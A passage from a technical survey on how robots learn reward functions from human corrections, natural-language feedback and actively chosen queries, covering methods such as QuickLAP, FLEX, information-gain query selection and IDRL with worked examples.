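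Research on physical corrections gives some reason for doubt. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm that placed coloured shapes into matching holes. Participants could push the arm towards the right hole whenever they thought it was about to fail. Without help, the arm would have succeeded in 25% of trials for some participants and 75% for others.

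People tended to withhold necessary corrections from the robot that performed poorly and to give unnecessary ones to the robot that performed well. Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite in both cases. People's corrections depended on their opinion of the robot as well as on its mistake. The result may not carry over to sentences, because pushing an arm takes more effort than speaking, and these people chose whether to respond rather than which feature to mention. But it suggests that the meaning of the same feedback could change as the robot improves.

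The method also assumes that each sentence concerns one feature. *ExTraCT* (2024), an earlier system for correcting trajectories with language, makes the same assumption and acknowledges that a complex correction can involve several features. Hirota and colleagues suggest having a language model split such a sentence into single requests before the reward learner uses it.

### Topics that were missing from the training data

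Suppose the user says "keep the spoon level". None of the kitchen sentences described the spoon's angle, but T5 still produces an embedding, with a length near 1 and a direction that may be meaningless. The system adds it to the trajectory and trains on the result just as it would if the embedding were meaningful. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their model is limited to feedback about objects it saw in pretraining, and propose using image annotations to generate sentences about every object in a scene.

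Covering every object would still leave out many of the things people care about. When Torne and colleagues let people name their own criteria for a robot plating toast, 295 pairs of trajectories produced 41 distinct labels. The kitchen robot's training sentences covered only three features, though some of the 41 labels may be synonyms. The criteria also changed as the robot improved. For a robot folding shorts, an annotator first judged whether each fold happened at all and later looked for wrinkles and poor alignment. A developer who settles the list of features at the start is likely to miss the ones that matter once the robot can do the basic task.

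One response is to let the user's words change the features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system in which a language model edits the robot's list of features after each correction. If the user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can write code for a new feature, the distance to the laptop. It can then broaden that feature to cover all electronics and remove an irrelevant feature, such as the distance to a bowl.

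Adding features is not always enough. In a simulated test, a system that could only add features earned the maximum normalised reward of 1.00 when the only problem with the robot's list was a missing feature, but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. FLEX does not need every object described in advance, but it uses the user's words only to decide which features matter. It still needs demonstrations to learn how much each one matters.

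## Reading reward weights directly from a person's words

If a robot already measures its distance from the pan, it can handle "stay farther from the pan" by matching the words to that feature and changing the feature's weight, without a learned embedding space. This doesn't require collecting paired trajectories and sentences first, but someone has to define the features, and the system needs a rule for turning words into numbers.

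### From sentiment to weights

Sumers and colleagues tested such a rule in a game. A learner has eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points depending on its colour and shape. Only the teacher can see these values. After each level the teacher types whatever they like, and the learner has to work out nine weights, one for each combination of three colours and three shapes.

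The system reduces each message to a sentiment score, positive for approval and negative for disapproval, and a list f of how much the message concerns each feature. The entries of f add up to 1. The system then assumes

sentiment = f · w + noise

where w holds the teacher's weights. This is linear regression with each message as one data point. The contents of f depend on the kind of message.

| Kind of message | Example | What f covers | Sentiment |
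|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Keep it up excellent" | Everything the learner just collected | +17 |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | The objects in that corner | +17 |
| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" | Yellow objects | −16 |

Praise can raise the weight of the wrong feature. Suppose the learner collects three pink squares and one yellow circle, and the teacher's reply has a sentiment of +17. The entries of f are 0.75 for pink squares and 0.25 for yellow circles. With the published settings (a prior variance of 25 for each weight and a noise variance of 0.5), the estimated weights rise from 0 to 19.8 for pink squares and 6.6 for yellow circles, even if the yellow circle lowered the learner's score. A description of pink squares with the same sentiment would raise only the pink-square weight, to 16.7.

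Sumers and colleagues built three learners. The literal learner applies the regression unchanged, which works badly for messages like "pink circles" that contain no word of approval. Such a message has a sentiment of zero, so the regression assigns pink circles a value of zero, although the teacher probably meant that they are good.

The pragmatic learner adds two assumptions about how people talk. It treats neutral messages as positive, giving them a sentiment of +15. The other assumption is that teachers mention what matters, so after each message the learner lowers the weights of the features the teacher left out. Yang and colleagues' implicit loss uses the sentences a person didn't say in a similar way.

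The third learner is a small neural network that predicts all nine weights from the message and the objects collected. Sumers and colleagues trained it on 388 episodes of human teaching, plus extra examples they made by swapping the colours and shapes in those episodes.

Those episodes came from 104 pairs of people, one teaching and one learning, who played ten levels per pair. Another 148 people then taught the artificial learners live. The replayed messages came from the human pairs, whose teachers could not respond to the artificial learners' mistakes. The table shows average scores as a percentage of the best possible score.

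| Learner | Replayed messages | Live teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Human | – | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner beat the literal one by an estimated 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). It nearly matched the human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their score after each level. The neural network did no better than the literal learner with live teachers, and it mishandled rare patterns such as descriptions of bad objects.

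The rule about unmentioned features suits this game, where the learner only has time to collect a few objects and needs to find the best ones, but it would be dangerous in the kitchen. A robot told to "move faster" would lower its weight on distance from the pan, and if that weight fell below zero, the robot would start to move towards the pan. Pulling the weights of unmentioned features towards zero would be safer, but the robot would still lose preferences that the user saw no need to repeat.

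Teachers mostly described the objects at first and switched to praise and criticism as the learner improved. When the pragmatic learner received only one kind of message, it scored 58.2% from descriptions, 50.4% from praise and criticism, and 31.7% from imperatives. A robot that learns this way may therefore get less informative messages as it improves.

For this experiment, Sumers and colleagues scored sentiment with VADER, a program designed for social media posts, and found colours and shapes by searching for a fixed list of synonyms. A classifier trained on 685 labelled messages sorted them into the three kinds. Language models have since replaced these tools. In *LLaMA-Based Models for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Šmíd, Přibáň and Král (2025) beat the previous best results on all four of their tasks by fine-tuning Orca 2, a small open model from 2023. The models they tested did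 much worse with only a prompt or a few examples. Robotics researchers usually prompt larger models instead of fine-tuning, because they have few labelled sentences about their own robot's features.

### Combining a sentence with a push

A person can also correct a robot by hand while explaining why. Someone who pushes an arm away from the pan will often slow it down too, so the push alone doesn't show which change they wanted. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, use the explanation to decide which weights should change. Their system works in four steps:

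1. It measures how much the push changed each feature of the planned trajectory. Call this change ΔΦ.
2. A language model reads the explanation and marks each feature as relevant or irrelevant. These marks form the mask.
3. A second call to the language model proposes a shift μ for each weight, with a confidence m between 0 and 1.
4. A formula combines the push, the mask and the shift into new weights.

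For each feature, the system picks the change in weight d that maximises

d × ΔΦ − d² / (2v) − (d − μ)² / (2σ²)

The first term favours changes that agree with the push. The second penalises any change, and the third penalises departures from the shift that the language model proposed. Setting the derivative to zero gives

new weight = old weight + (σ² × ΔΦ + μ) / (σ²/v + 1)

The mask sets v to 1 for a relevant feature and one millionth for an irrelevant one, so an irrelevant feature's weight hardly moves. The confidence m sets σ² = [1.2 × (1 − m) / (m + 0.001)]². This variance is small when the language model is confident, which keeps the result close to μ, and large when the model is unsure, which lets the push determine the result.

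In the kitchen, suppose a push raises the distance feature by 0.4 and lowers the speed feature by 0.3. The user says "stay away from the pan". The language model marks only distance as relevant and proposes a shift of 3 with confidence 0.8. The system limits every shift to five times the size of ΔΦ, so the 3 becomes 2. With σ² = 0.09, the distance weight rises by

(0.09 × 0.4 + 2) / (0.09 + 1) = 1.87

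If the user had only said "careful!", the model might have marked both features and proposed shifts of 1 and −0.5 with confidence 0.2.

| Feedback | Change in distance weight | Change in speed weight |
|---|---|---|
| Push alone | +0.40 | −0.30 |
| Push and "stay away from the pan" | +1.87 | 0.00 |
| Push and "careful!" | +0.43 | −0.31 |

A clear sentence stops the robot from learning that the user dislikes speed, while a vague one gives almost the same result as the push alone. A confident sentence can even outweigh a mistaken push. When one participant told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it, the formula kept the weights from shifting the wrong way.

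If the push doesn't change a feature, the limit on μ is zero, and nothing the user says can change that feature's weight. QuickLAP in this form therefore can't learn from speech alone. The language model also receives ΔΦ before it proposes a shift, so the shift isn't independent evidence and the formula counts part of the push twice.

A mistake in the mask also does more harm than one in the confidence score. If the language model wrongly marks a feature as irrelevant, v is so small that even a confident shift has no effect. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately GPT-4o picks out the relevant parts of a robot's state, such as the position of a laptop. Given clear instructions, it found every relevant part, but 21% of the parts it picked were irrelevant. Given ambiguous instructions, it missed some relevant parts and a larger share of its picks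 were irrelevant.

Hwang and colleagues learn from demonstrations with a softer mask. During training, they add random noise to the parts marked irrelevant and penalise any resulting change in the reward. The reward function therefore learns to ignore those parts unless the demonstrations strongly support using them. With GPT-4o's imperfect masks, this approach still worked, while deleting the marked parts worked poorly. The soft mask needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than a method that used language without a mask. A larger v for features marked irrelevant could probably give QuickLAP some of this robustness.

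### How much QuickLAP reduces the error

Abi Nader and colleagues report that QuickLAP cuts the error in the learned weights by over 70% compared with learning from pushes alone and with a version that uses the mask but not the proposed shifts. To calculate the error, they scale the learned and true weights to the same length, then divide the squared distance between them by the number of features. A simulated user corrected the robot and gave one of six explanations, from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone".

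| Simulated task | Push only | Push and mask | QuickLAP | Reduction against push only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road with a cone | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 70% |
| Cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Cone, puddle and car | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 23% |
| Several cones, puddles and cars | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 35% |
| Robot arm avoiding a block | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 56% |

The 70% figure holds only for the two simplest roads. The average error over the four roads fell by 59%, and the reduction compared with the masked version exceeded 70% only on the road with a cone and a puddle. The improvement is still large, but it was smallest on two of the roads with the most features to tell apart.

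A version that used only the language model's shifts did about as well as the full system in these simulations. But when fifteen non-experts taught a simulated car with a steering wheel and their voice, using each of the three methods once, QuickLAP's error was significantly lower than that of pushes alone (p = 0.040) and of language alone (p = 0.015). Participants said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any of the car's features, and the physical correction supplied the missing information.

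Participants ranked QuickLAP above both alternatives and found it more understandable and collaborative than pushes alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable. Abi Nader and colleagues showed participants the behaviour to teach, so the study measured how well people could convey a given goal, not how well the system learned their own preferences. Each correction took about 3 to 6 seconds to process, which is fine for a kitchen robot but slow for a car.

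All of this depends on the language model's confidence being meaningful, which Abi Nader and colleagues assumed but did not test. Mahmud and colleagues use the spread of the model's repeated answers instead of asking for a confidence score. This requires more calls to the model, and a model that makes the same mistake every time would still look certain.

### Should words set the weights at all?

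*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* argues instead that words should determine which features the robot has, and demonstrations should determine their weights. "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" makes it obvious that the laptop matters, but doesn't specify how far the robot should detour to avoid it. A demonstration shows the size of the detour but not the reason for it.

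FLEX, the feature-editing system described earlier, implements this idea. After adding, broadening or removing features, it fits the weights to demonstrations, assuming that people's behaviour roughly maximises their reward.

The experiments compare FLEX with three other ways of editing features. ALGAE, from *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025), only adds features. The second method starts from a long list and removes the irrelevant ones, and the third asks a language model to rewrite the whole list at once. In a simple grid world where the robot's list needed all three kinds of edit, FLEX earned 0.99 of the maximum normalised reward, against 0.69, 0.83 and 0.78 for the others. Scores for rewriting the whole list varied widely, from 0.64 to 0.99 over seven scenarios.

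A longer test used sequences of five corrections to a simulated robot arm. In one, the arm carries coffee past a bowl. The user first mistakenly asks it to go near the bowl, then tells it not to spill on the laptop, and then tells it to ignore the bowl. In the fourth stage, a phone lies next to the laptop. The robot avoids both, so the user is satisfied, but its list contains only the laptop. The error appears in the fifth stage, when the laptop is gone and the robot carries the coffee over the phone. FLEX then broadens "laptop" to "electronics".

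This sequence shows a weakness of any method that learns only from reactions to behaviour. In the fourth stage the robot behaved correctly for the wrong reason, and neither a comparison nor a sentence about that trajectory would have exposed the problem. A user who could read the list of features might have noticed that the phone was missing from it.

FLEX kept its reward high through all five stages, while the other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated. Still, in 105 trials of each type of edit, it made errors in 8.6% of additions, 5.7% of broadenings and 3.8% of removals. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one.

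Twelve people then corrected the robot in their own words. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE on task performance, understanding their intent and leaving other behaviour alone. Only the difference in understanding was significant between FLEX and the method that starts from a long list. When the researchers combined the participants' sentences with demonstrations on a real robot arm, FLEX again learned the intended reward. But experts provided those demonstrations, so the study didn't test whether ordinary users can supply both kinds of feedback.

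These results don't show that words are a poor source of weights, because every method in the comparison learned its weights from demonstrations and none read them from sentences as QuickLAP does. The strict division also discards information. If the user says "stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX ignores the request for more distance because the laptop is already on its list. Even "don't spill coffee on my laptop" reveals the sign of the weight, which FLEX has to recover from demonstrations.

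It is more plausible to take the feature and the direction from the sentence and get the size of the weight from another source. QuickLAP partly does this, since the push limits how far a sentence can move a weight. For people who can't demonstrate the task, pairwise comparisons could provide the size, because a choice between a faster trajectory and one farther from the pan is direct evidence of how the person trades speed against distance.

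### Named features or learned embeddings?

| | Named features | Learned embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | A definition or a piece of code for each feature | 321–448 trajectories and 496–660 sentences per robot set-up in Yang and colleagues |
| Input from the robot | Positions and identities of objects | Camera images and joint readings |
| Readability | People can read the list and the weights | The numbers have no clear meaning |
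| New objects | A language model can write or broaden a feature | Usually needs new training data |
| Typical error | Picks the wrong feature, or has none for the request | Gets the direction slightly wrong or mixes features |

Named features need less data, but the difference is smaller than it looks. Yang and colleagues used hand-written features to label their trajectories, so they did much of the same design work before training. Perception is the bigger practical difference, because QuickLAP and FLEX get exact object positions from a simulator or a prepared scene description. A real kitchen robot would have to recognise and locate the pan before it could calculate the distance, while an embedding network can learn from the images directly.

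Readable features also let the robot ask better questions. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot names the feature it is unsure about before it requests a demonstration. If its features were entries of an embedding, it would have no simple way to tell the user which one it was unsure about.

For new objects, the evidence favours methods that reason about meaning. *GIFT* (2026) uses a language model to infer the person's intent, then reuses a learned reward by matching new objects to old ones that play the same role. With more than 50 unseen objects, this predicted preferences better than matching objects by the similarity of their image or text embeddings. However, the language model sometimes inferred too broad or too narrow an intent, and the experiments supplied clean written descriptions of every object. FLEX has a related weakness, since its common-sense guesses fail for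 unusual preferences, and a user who keeps a broken laptop as a coaster, for example, would have to correct it.

A system with named features can make a large mistake from one sentence, such as reversing the sign of a weight, but a developer can find it by reading the weights. A system that uses an embedding can make a smaller mistake that nobody would see in the numbers. For example, "move faster" may also slightly raise the reward for passing near the pan, and this might only show up when the kitchen changes.

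Named features are therefore better when people can say what matters and the robot can measure it, especially when safety matters. Embeddings work better for qualities that people recognise on sight but struggle to define, such as whether a movement looks hesitant. A robot could use both, with named features for the pan and the laptop and an embedding for the style of movement.

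## Choosing which trajectory to show next

A robot that learns from sentences still has to choose which trajectories to show the user. If it keeps showing trajectories that the user has no complaint about, it will learn little, however well it understands language. The usual solution is to estimate how much the robot would learn from the user's answer to each candidate query, then show the query with the highest estimate.

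### The system's uncertainty and the person's

The information gain of a query, as defined earlier, is

Gain(Q) = H(w) − average of H(w | Q, a), over the possible answers a

In this form, the system would have to work out a new posterior for every possible answer to every candidate query. Bayes' rule gives a shortcut. Since entropy is the average of −log₂ of a probability, the gain is the average of

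log₂ [P(w | Q, a) / P(w)]

where w comes from the system's current probabilities and a is an answer that someone with those weights might give. By Bayes' rule, the ratio inside the brackets equals P(a | Q, w) / P(a | Q). Substituting this and turning each part back into an entropy gives the formula behind the one-bit limit on comparisons:

Gain(Q) = H(a | Q) − average of H(a | Q, w), over the possible weights w

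The first term is the system's uncertainty about the person's answer, and the second is the person's own uncertainty about it. The best query is one whose answer the system can't predict but the person can give with confidence.

This version needs only the response model and some samples from the posterior. Bıyık and colleagues draw M sets of weights and calculate

Gain(Q) ≈ (1/M) × Σ P(a | Q, w) × log₂ [P(a | Q, w) / P̄(a)]

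where the sum runs over all the answers and sampled weights, and P̄(a) is the average of P(a | Q, w) over the samples. In their simulations they used 100 samples and chose from 500,000 randomly generated pairs of trajectories.

### Why an unpredictable answer is not enough

The method that Sadigh and colleagues introduced in 2017 uses a different score, volume removal. When the person gives answer a, each set of weights keeps a fraction P(a | Q, w) of its probability, before rescaling, and loses the rest. The expected loss is

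Volume removed(Q) = 1 − Σ P(a | Q)², over the possible answers

With two possible answers, this score is at most 0.5, which it reaches whenever the system assigns both answers equal probability. It doesn't account for the person's uncertainty. The table compares it with information gain for three pairs of kitchen trajectories, with users who are 90% accurate when they care about the difference.

| Pair shown | System's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain | Volume removed |
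|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical trajectories | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One is faster | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| One is faster and farther from the pan | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.5 |

Volume removal gives all three pairs the maximum score, even though the answer to the first is a pure guess. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a query made of identical trajectories always gets the maximum. (Their printed proof averages the squared probabilities differently, which would give a perfectly easy question a score of zero, but the identical pair still gets the maximum.) Information gain gives the identical pair the lowest possible score.

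Volume removal has still worked in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the optimisation, which usually makes the search algorithm stop at another pair before it finds the useless one. But this is not dependable, as Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues found in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, where volume removal was a baseline and often got stuck.

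Bıyık and colleagues tested information gain and volume removal with 15 participants on two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into a basket, and with 12 participants on a real robot arm reaching past obstacles. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each method, in random order. Participants rated the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the trajectory that the robot planned after learning from those questions. Simulated users made far fewer mistakes with information gain than with volume removal, but only slightly fewer than with random questions. Random questions are seldom as close to a tie as the ones volume removal picks.

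Information gain can distinguish easy questions from hard ones only if the response model is right about what people find easy. The system can learn a person's rationality coefficient along with their weights by sampling both together. But it will then choose some questions because they reveal how noisy the person's answers are, rather than the weights the robot needs. Bıyık and colleagues also derive a version that counts only information about the weights, but it requires much more computation.

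### Choosing one question at a time

The system picks the best next question without planning later ones, because finding the best whole sequence is computationally intractable. Bıyık and colleagues give a guarantee for this greedy strategy when the candidate questions form a finite set and sampling errors are negligible. The strategy gets at least a fraction 1 − ε of the information in the best sequence after asking ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For example, getting 90% of the information takes at most about 2.3 times as many questions.

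The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that the more answers the system already has, the less another one adds on average. This holds for a list of questions fixed in advance, but an adaptive system can do better than the average. Suppose a kitchen user answers perfectly. A pair that differs only in speed gives 0.5 bits at first, because half of the possible users don't care about speed. If the robot first asks which feature matters, the same pair gives 1 bit when the user says "speed" and nothing when the user says "distance", so the average is still 0.5. But an adaptive robot would respond to "distance" by showing a pair that differs in distance, and so get 1 bit in both cases.

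The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a robot that chooses each question based on the last answer. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, note that no guarantee is known for information gain in that setting. The scores in common use lack a stronger property, adaptive submodularity, under which returns diminish after every possible answer and not just on average. If a score had this property, greedy selection would achieve at least 63% of the best possible improvement.

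### When to stop asking

The stopping rule mentioned earlier, from Bıyık and colleagues, compares each question's gain with its cost, with both in bits.

Suppose the kitchen robot asks a question only if the expected gain is above 0.1 bits, and it can show either of the two mixed pairs from earlier. One pair compares a fast, distant trajectory with a slow, near one, and the other compares fast and near with slow and distant. The user is 90% accurate. If the robot alternates between the pairs and the answers are consistent, the expected gains from the first four questions are 0.53, 0.53, 0.21 and 0.21 bits. A fifth question would have an expected gain of only 0.03 bits, so the robot stops after the fourth answer, when the leading hypothesis has a probability of 98%. If the user contradicts an earlier answer about the same pair, the expected gain for that pair returns to 0.53 bits and the robot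 continues.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that this stopping rule is optimal, again using diminishing returns. The answers to a list of questions together provide at most the sum of their separate gains, so if no single question provides more information than its penalty now, no list can provide more than its total penalty. But this argument has the same gap as the guarantee for greedy selection. Suppose asking which feature matters has a penalty of 1.1 bits, and showing a pair that differs in one feature has a penalty of 0.6. With perfect answers, these questions provide 1 bit and 0.5 bits, so the rule stops the robot immediately. Yet asking about the feature and then showing the matching pair would provide 2 bits for a total penalty of 1.7. The gap only matters when one question makes the next much more valuable, and a designer can guard against it by checking two-question plans before stopping.

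The cost has to be set by judgment. Bıyık and colleagues based it on when learning levelled off for 100 simulated users, then tested it on 100 others. In that test, stopping by the rule gave nearly the highest total of information minus cost.

### One trajectory and a sentence

Hirota and colleagues apply the same rule to comparative language feedback, where the query is a single trajectory and the possible answers are sentences. The table shows what the four kitchen users would say about three trajectories if they answered perfectly and had the option of saying that a trajectory was fine.

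| Trajectory shown | Wants faster | Wants slower | Wants farther | Wants nearer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling speed and distance | "Faster" | "Slower" | "Farther" | "Nearer" | 2 bits |
| Top speed, middling distance | "Fine" | "Slower" | "Farther" | "Nearer" | 2 bits |
| Top speed, greatest distance | "Fine" | "Slower" | "Fine" | "Nearer" | 1.5 bits |

Each user would respond differently to the middling trajectory, so one answer identifies the user. At top speed and greatest distance, two of the users would say "fine", so that answer doesn't distinguish them. The middle row shows that "fine" can be as informative as a request if only one of the possible users would say it.

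If the interface doesn't accept "fine" and satisfied users pick one of the four requests at random, the gain from the third trajectory falls to 0.81 bits. The robot would then learn much more by showing trajectories with obvious room for improvement, even though they are worse examples of the task.

Real sentences and weights don't come in sets of four, so Hirota and colleagues approximate. For choosing queries, they assume that the reward is linear in the trajectory embedding. After each answer, their system

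1. approximates the posterior over the reward weights with a bell curve and draws samples from it,
2. draws samples of the sentence embeddings that users with those weights might produce,
3. uses both sets of samples to score every candidate trajectory, and
4. shows the trajectory with the highest score.

The bell curve in the first step is a Laplace approximation. It is centred on the most probable weights, and its width depends on how sharply the posterior falls away from that peak. For example, suppose the initial estimate of a single speed weight has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the user then prefers a trajectory that is 1 unit faster. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the peak moves to 0.40, and the approximation's standard deviation is 0.90. The approximation is fast enough to repeat after every answer, but it has only one peak, so it cannot represent a posterior split between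 two very different kinds of user.

The system makes its final ranking of trajectories with the neural network described earlier, trained on all the sentences collected, rather than with this linear reward. Hirota and colleagues also tried using the average of the sampled weights directly. The results were worse, and they fluctuated between rounds because the system drew new samples each time, whereas the network changed gradually.

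Because the system uses two reward models, the trajectories it picks to resolve the linear model's uncertainty may not resolve the network's. For example, the linear model can't represent a preference for a moderate pace, so the selection method doesn't favor trajectories that test speeds on either side of it. Hirota and colleagues suggest developing selection methods for more flexible rewards.

### A missing weight in the published score

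The formulas that Hirota and colleagues print for steps 2 and 3 need correcting before anyone implements them. Apart from constants that don't affect which trajectory wins, the score is

average of log₂ [P(l | τ, w) / P̄(l)], over all the sampled sentences l and weights w

Unlike the estimator for pairwise comparisons, this one has no factor P(l | τ, w) in front of the logarithm. That factor gives likely answers more weight than unlikely ones.

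Suppose there are two sampled sets of weights and two possible sentences. For a useful trajectory, a user with the first set would say the first sentence with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, and these probabilities would be reversed for a user with the second set. For a useless trajectory, either user would say each sentence with probability 0.5.

| Score | Useful trajectory | Useless trajectory |
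|---|---|---|
| As printed, with one shared set of sentences | −0.74 | 0 |
| With the weight P(l \| τ, w) | 0.53 | 0 |
| As printed, with sentences drawn separately for each set of weights | 0.53 | 0 |

The printed score picks the useless trajectory here, and it ranks uninformative trajectories highest in general. The average of several numbers' logarithms is never more than the logarithm of their average, so with a shared set of sentences the score can't exceed zero. It equals zero only when all sampled users are equally likely to say any given sentence, in which case the answer reveals nothing.

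The factor disappears in the derivation in the paper's appendix, where one step replaces an average over the sentences a user would say with an unweighted average over the sampled sentences. This is correct if the system draws a separate set of sentences for each sampled user, because likely sentences then turn up more often. Out of ten sentences drawn for the first user above, about nine would be the first sentence. But the main text describes a single set of sentences, which would need the explicit weight.

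### Turning dot products into probabilities

The other problem is the response model, which gives the probability of each sentence. The printed version is

P(l | τ, w) = ψ(l) · (w − φ) / Σ ψ(l′) · (w − φ), over all the sentences l′

where ψ(l) is the embedding of the sentence and φ that of the trajectory shown. The weights w also stand for the user's ideal trajectory. Hirota and colleagues justify this by assuming that both have a length of about 1, since the unit vector with the highest reward then points in exactly the same direction as w. A sentence should be more likely if it points from the shown trajectory towards the ideal one.

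Unlike probabilities, though, dot products can be negative. If a user cares only about speed, with w = (1, 0), and the trajectory is at (0.6, 0.8), the difference is (0.4, −0.8). The dot products are then 0.4 for "faster", −0.4 for "slower", −0.8 for "farther" and 0.8 for "nearer". They add up to zero, so the formula divides by zero. This happens whenever every sentence has an exact opposite, as most of the requests in the training data roughly do.

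The standard repair is a softmax, which makes every term positive before dividing:

P(l | τ, w) = exp(β × ψ(l) · (w − φ)) / Σ exp(β × ψ(l′) · (w − φ))

Here β is the rationality coefficient. The softmax gives every sentence a nonzero probability, so one unexpected remark can't permanently rule out the true weights. With a Gaussian prior, it also gives the posterior a single peak, which suits the Laplace approximation.

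The softmax fixes the arithmetic but exposes a problem with the model. With β = 5, it predicts that the user in the example would say "nearer" 88% of the time and "faster" only 12%, even though this user doesn't care about the pan. This happens because the ideal trajectory (1, 0) happens to be a middling distance from the pan, and the model gives every departure from the ideal equal weight.

The simulated users in the same paper behave more sensibly, because they multiply each gap by the weight on that feature before choosing what to mention. For this user, the results are 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 for speed and 0 × (−0.8) = 0 for distance. With the same β, the user mentions speed 88% of the time.

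This rule needs separate features, but the entries of an embedding don't correspond to features. Hirota and colleagues already wrote features to label their training data, so a system like theirs could use those for selection and keep the embeddings for interpreting sentences. It could also look up the best recorded trajectory for each sampled set of weights. It would then not have to assume that the robot can reach an ideal point in every direction, an assumption that fails in the kitchen, where the spoon hangs above the pan.

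To help choose the next trajectory, the response model has to represent how much room for improvement each trajectory leaves. A simpler model, in which the user always asks for the change their weights favour most, would predict the same request for every trajectory when the reward is linear, because the value of a change then doesn't depend on the trajectory shown, as explained earlier. It would therefore give no basis for choosing one trajectory over another.

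The experiments may still have used the correct formulas, because the program may differ from the printed equations. In simulation, active querying learned faster than random querying, which would be surprising if the program had consistently picked the least informative trajectories. Anyone who builds on the method should check how the program weights each sentence and turns dot products into probabilities. The research group, USC Lira Lab, lists a public repository called "language-preference-learning".

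### Disagreement between networks

When the reward is a neural network, a bell curve over its weights is harder to calculate. A common substitute is an ensemble of networks trained on the same answers from different starting points. The networks' predictions should differ most where the answers leave the reward uncertain.

Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) uses the same information-gain formula, with the networks in place of the sampled weights. If one network assigns a probability of 0.9 to the user preferring trajectory A and another assigns 0.1, the gain is 0.53 bits. If both assign 0.5, the gain is zero because their predictions are the same.

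Query by committee is simpler. In the version that Hirota and colleagues tested, the system shows the trajectory whose predicted reward varies most between networks, without considering what the person would say about it. In the kitchen example, the four possible users can stand in for four networks, with speed and distance measured from their middle values. A trajectory at (0, 0) has a reward of zero for every user, so the variance is zero. At top speed and greatest distance, (1, 1), the rewards are 1, −1, 1 and −1, so the variance is 1. Query by committee would therefore show the second trajectory, which yields 1.5 bits, instead of the first, which yields 2.

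In the simulations, all the active methods were competitive, and the differences between them were smaller than this example might suggest. The method with the linear reward predicted the user's choices best in both simulators. It found good trajectories slightly sooner than the others in Meta-World and about as fast in Robosuite. Hirota and colleagues suspect that their networks were too similar, because the simulated users had simple linear rewards that all the networks could learn. The networks might disagree more usefully about a person with more complicated tastes.

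BALD also works less well when a system must choose many questions before it gets any answers. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for text, where developers send questions to annotators in batches. The highest-scoring questions tend to be near-duplicates because the scores don't change until the model is retrained. The paper describes an earlier attempt to use BALD for this purpose that found no benefit over random selection.

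Melo and colleagues add a second term to the score:

score = BALD gain + β × entropy of the prompts chosen so far, including this one

β sets the balance between the terms. The entropy is high when the prompts are spread out in a language model's embedding space, so favoring high entropy keeps the system from asking about the same thing twice. The system can update the entropy term after each selection without retraining. Compared with random selection, the method needed 33% fewer human judgments on one dataset and 68% fewer on another. Repeated questions would be a problem for a household robot that retrains overnight and asks ten questions the next morning, but not for one that updates its reward after every sentence.

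### Learning only what affects behaviour

Information gain gives equal weight to all uncertainty about the reward, including uncertainty that doesn't affect what the robot should do. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a robot that collects food in a small maze and has time for only four steps. Two routes could be the best. Both pick up a cherry and neither can reach a pear, but one picks up an apple and the other some corn. Choosing between them takes two questions, one about how the person rates the apple and one about the corn. Learning the whole reward would also require asking about the cherry and the pear.

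Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL) samples reward functions from the posterior and finds the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, for each. It picks the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain, then selects the question that provides the most information about that difference.

In one set of experiments, simulated robots had to move down a corridor and stop at a goal, with 20 ratings of short clips to learn from. The table gives the regret, which is the reward lost compared with the best policy.

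| Method | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the whole reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, updating its policies after every answer | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, updating its policies once | 7.6 | 12 |

Ordinary information gain did no better than random questions here, because it chose questions about parts of the corridor that didn't affect the choice of policy. In a simulated driving task, where every feature matters for most trajectories, information gain's results were close to IDRL's. When Lindner and colleagues scaled IDRL up to neural networks and 1,400 comparisons, it learned faster on average over eight tasks but did worse than random questions in a few of them.

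IDRL's main drawback is computing time. For the swimming robot, the full version took about 40 hours, compared with 2 to 3 for the simpler methods. Updating the policies only once cut this to about 20 hours, but the extra calculations needed to choose each question still made IDRL slower. A robot that chooses from a fixed set of recorded trajectories doesn't have to train policies, because it can find the best trajectory for a sampled reward with a quick search. IDRL also learns a reward for a single environment, and Lindner and colleagues warn that this reward may not carry over well to others. This is a serious limitation for a household robot, which has to apply the same preferences when the kitchen changes.

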